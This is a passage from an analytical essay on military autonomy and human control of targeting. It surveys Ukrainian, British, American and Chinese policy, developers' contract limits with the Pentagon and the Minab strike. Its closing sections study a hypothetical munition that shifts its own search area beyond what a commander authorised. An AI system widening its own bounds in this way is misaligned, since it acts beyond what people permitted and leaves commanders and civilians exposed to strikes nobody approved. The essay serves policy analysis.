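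Ukraine reportedly went further about two years ago, in a one-off trial in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* repeats this account, which comes from an official quoted in New Scientist. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies automated war, calls the trial "the Rubicon moment", which implies a point of no return. But if the trial really was a one-off, Ukraine found that such drones could kill and then, at least for a time, did not make a practice of using them. That is evidence against the causal form, though the Saker Scout may be evidence that Ukraine later did make a practice of it.

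It is easier to show that each step makes the next one cheaper. A drone with last-mile guidance already carries a camera and a computer. Software trained to recognise one class of object can run on a cheap consumer board, so an army that has bought the guidance needs little more to let the drone choose its own target. An enemy cannot tell from a distance whether a drone is doing so, and investigators may find out only if they recover readable software from a wreck. Each side can therefore suspect the other of already letting drones choose targets, and use that suspicion as a reason to do the same.

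An army can counter jamming, though, and still have people choose the targets. Russia first did this at scale with fibre-optic drones, which the pilot controls through a trailing cable that can't be jammed. It later relied on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

Present evidence suggests that last-mile guidance has made autonomous targeting cheaper, but does not show that it has made such targeting more likely than jamming alone would have. Monthly counts for each unit of missions flown without a designated target would do much to settle this question, particularly if they compared units that had fibre-optic drones with units that did not. Neither army has published such counts.

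### Britain's rule about human involvement

In May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but also an ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was needed because Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human involved. The newspaper reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

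The written rule is looser than that principle. A 2022 policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but does not require a person to choose each target. Carns could therefore insist that his views were consistent with current policy. He added that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Experts whom the newspaper consulted thought that no specific British commitment banned removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that removing people could put great pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

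The UK government told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. On that definition, a munition that selects which tanks to attack is not fully autonomous if someone has decided that signing an order in advance is enough involvement for the context. A government could move from approving each strike to approving zones without changing this wording, so unchanged wording is weak evidence that the limit has held.

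The debate has drawn in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), which was mostly about other issues. Its published summary lists aims of cutting the cost of regulation and making the rules "as permissive and simple as possible", but does not mention who chooses targets.

David Omand's change of mind is more relevant. Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell fighters from civilians. In June 2026, according to Vesti's *Роботи с морал?* (2026), he told The Guardian that machines could now attack lawful targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning, with a person supervising but not approving each strike. He attributed his change of mind to the faster pace of war and the arrival of generative AI. Changing one's mind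 because the technology has changed is different from sliding down a slippery slope, even if both lead to the same position.

Britain's spending on military AI has moved faster than its policy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) count more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military systems on battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use these systems.

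Yet in early December 2026 the government was still defending the old formula. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Britain had also tightened its position slightly by joining the Geneva consensus on preparing a new instrument, after previously considering existing law sufficient. Article 36, a campaign group, complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain had stayed out of a statement backing negotiations at an earlier session.

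The UK Ministry of Defence's plans for its Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, support both automation and human control. One guiding principle in the ministry's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) is "Assume automation; prove trust". The book also calls for humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this unfortunate wording gives the decisions to the software. The intended meaning is almost certainly the reverse, since the book's example has human operators validating what the AI proposes.

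### American doctrine and purchases

In April 2026 the US armed forces revised their manual on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. The manual contrasts present systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without providing any.

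This is a forecast, not a permission, but a forecast in an official manual can help make the next step seem normal. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the decades-long use of Phalanx guns in automatic mode, unless the department does not count their software as AI.

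On 17 June the US Air Force ordered two competing uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, into production. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Hindustan Times. The Pentagon buys their autonomy software separately, and the YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' programs in mid-flight. The Air Force describes the first two aircraft it received as semi-autonomous. Because a software update can give them new tactics, only policy and testing would keep them semi-autonomous.

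The US government made other decisions during the year:

- The budget for 2027, published in April, sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, although David Petraeus, a former CIA director, says the country has no doctrine for autonomous formations, as Vesti reports.
- In July the Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Automatic aiming still leaves room for a person to decide whether to fire.
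- The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, put a single manager in charge of buying unmanned systems, as reported by Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.
- In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo then set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December.

The $54 billion also covers remotely piloted machines, so it does not measure how much decision-making is passing to software. A new command could make limits firmer by making one commander responsible for them. But organisations with budgets tend to look for uses for what they buy, and the new command would exist to wage autonomous warfare.

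### Terms between developers and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day prove necessary. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

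Anthropic's limit held under heavy pressure, but its scope was narrow. According to Vesti, technology from Anthropic and the software company Palantir helped US forces shorten the time from choosing a target to striking it in the war with Iran. A limit based on reliability will also weaken as the software improves, but Asaro's objection would not.

According to the terms OpenAI published, its agreement with the Pentagon bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little to existing requirements. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not approval of each strike, so the clause would probably allow an order limited to a zone. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract.

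OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud. This may be the firmer limit, because a munition without a radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. But an officer at headquarters could still use one to propose the target class, the rectangle and the hours.

### When limits have held

Companies and governments have sometimes chosen not to give weapons more autonomy when they could have. DoDAAM's customers asked for safeguards on a turret that could fire by itself. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 prohibits a semi-autonomous drone from choosing new targets when it loses its link, even though jamming gives militaries a reason to allow it.

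In 2019, the US Army's plans for Atlas, a system to help the gunners of ground vehicles aim, raised fears that robots would choose whom to shoot. The Defense Department responded by restating existing rules without adding new ones. It said humans would always make the final decision, according to the BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots*. It also promised that people would keep a veto, which is a weaker safeguard because a gun subject only to a veto can fire if nobody intervenes.

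During the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. An algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date information, and the people checking it missed the mistake, according to Cole and Wilkinson. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some American staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir afterwards added a function that re-examines the intelligence and flags reasons to disqualify a target. This stricter safeguard may well save lives, but it also gives software part of a check that people had failed to make.

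Minab also shows how authority can shift from officers to a system without any new weapon or rule. If officers get used to accepting the system's suggestions, their approval gradually becomes less of a check, even though the procedure stays the same. The 20-second approvals reported for Lavender are the extreme case. Checking compliance with a treaty limit on munitions would not reveal this shift, but an army could look for it by recording how often its officers reject suggestions.

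Jenkins thinks a weapon becomes much harder to give up once it has shown its value in battle, and that the people seeking a ban have basically lost the race. The record of other weapons partly supports him. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them, and that ban has held. Five states left the mine ban when they thought they needed mines. Poison gas is the main exception. Armies used it on a large scale in the First World War, and states prohibited its use in 1925. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had stocks of gas but largely kept it off the battlefield, in large part because they feared retaliation, and also because gas was less useful than its supporters had hoped. Autonomous drones seem to be more useful, and an army that hesitates to use them may gain nothing in return.

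Limits can hold, even in a long war, but vague ones are hard to defend because nobody can tell when someone has broken them. Where a limit is set therefore affects whether it lasts, as well as whether it is right.

### Four places to draw the line

One could require a person to pick each target, define the class of targets, set the area and time, or make any changes to these bounds.

| What a person must do | If bounds authorise every strike | If authority cannot pass to a machine | If authorisation needs strict limits |
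|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the individual target | Not required | Required, with time to deliberate | Required when the target is a person |
| Define the class | Required | Not enough | Required, and limited to military objects such as tanks |
| Set the area and time | Required, at any size | Not enough | Required, and small enough to foresee the effects |
| Make any change to the bounds | Required | Not enough | Required |

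**Picking the target** is the clearest of these lines in principle, because a person either chose a given tank or did not. In practice, it is hard to judge how much thought went into the choice. Requiring a person to pick each target would also rule out automatic missile defence unless states made an exception.

**Defining the class** of targets may not be entirely the commander's decision. In the Saker Scout, somebody at the manufacturer presumably chose the 47 categories and the images that represent them. A commander who selects "armoured vehicle" from a menu accepts another person's idea of what one looks like. The class can also grow in small steps, from tanks to armoured carriers to any truck seen near them, and each addition may look reasonable to the officer who makes it.

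Limits on area and time are numerical, so investigators can check them. But these limits too can be raised gradually, and the weapon may not stay within them. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of the jamming. If so, the drones hit the type of target they were meant to hit, but outside their intended area. However carefully the coordinates were entered, no Ukrainian commander had authorised an attack on Latvia.

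**Control over changes** concerns who sets the bounds rather than how wide they are, so this line is fairly resistant to small steps. In JURIST, the lawyer Elliot Winter lists fixed mission parameters as one of five conditions drawn from the Geneva chair's text. The others are a chain of command, foreseeable effects, a means of deactivation and a defined area. He considers a weapon that lacks any one of these to be beyond appropriate supervision, and thinks direct control throughout is safest. But a rule about changes does not by itself limit how large a zone the commander sets at the start.

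An army could sensibly adopt more than one limit, because their weaknesses differ. A numerical cap on area and time stops the zone from growing from one order to the next, and a rule about changes stops it from growing during the operation.

### A system that widens its own bounds

All three views seem to rule out the system that follows the enemy from the bridge to the ford. Those who think authority can never pass to a machine had already rejected the zone order. On the other two views, the commander's judgement about the rectangle authorised the strikes, and he made no judgement about the ford.

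A defender of the system could answer that the commander knew it could move and authorised that too, but this works only if he set an outer limit. Suppose the rectangle's two-kilometre side runs along the river, and the order lets the system slide it up to three kilometres upstream. The system never searches more than two square kilometres at once, but the commander has authorised strikes anywhere in a strip of five square kilometres and has to judge the whole strip. The system has moved within bounds that a person set, as an ordinary munition does. If the order has no outer limit, the commander has described only an enemy to pursue, and neither view that accepts zone orders would give a reason to accept this one.

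By contrast, changes that narrow the bounds are compatible with all three views. If a munition ends its search early because the road has filled with cars, it attacks nothing beyond what the commander had already permitted.

The Geneva draft of 3 September barred systems from making "material" changes to their missions without human involvement. If a shift of 400 metres is not material, a system could make ten of them and end up four kilometres away. The test therefore has to measure the total change from what a person last set, whether in distance, time or types of vehicle.

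Some governments would allow more than the three views do. Israel wanted to restrict only changes that would violate IHL. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva experts, China listed five features of an unacceptable weapon. It is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and it learns from its surroundings until its functions exceed what people expected.

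A weapon presumably needs all five of China's features to count as unacceptable, because lethality alone would rule out a rifle. On that reading, the system at the ford does not count as unacceptable, since the staff can still switch it off and it attacks only armoured vehicles. Cutting the radio link would stop the staff from switching it off but would not make its attacks indiscriminate. If the system moved its rectangle by following an engineer's rule, it did not learn anything either. Adding fuel lorries to its own target class would bring it closer to the fifth feature, learning, but it would still lack the fourth, indiscriminate effect. Since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, a ban on only those weapons with all five features would prohibit very little that is now lawful.

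China also described acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, comply with IHL and allow people to suspend them at any time. The system at the ford hardly fits that description, since no person decided that it should go there. It falls between the two categories, and its status depends largely on what "under human control" means. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. One soldier could probably stop 200 drones with a single command, but could not examine 200 targets or notice that one drone had moved its search area. If the ability to stop a system is enough for control, a system could keep widening its own bounds until someone stopped it and still meet China's test.
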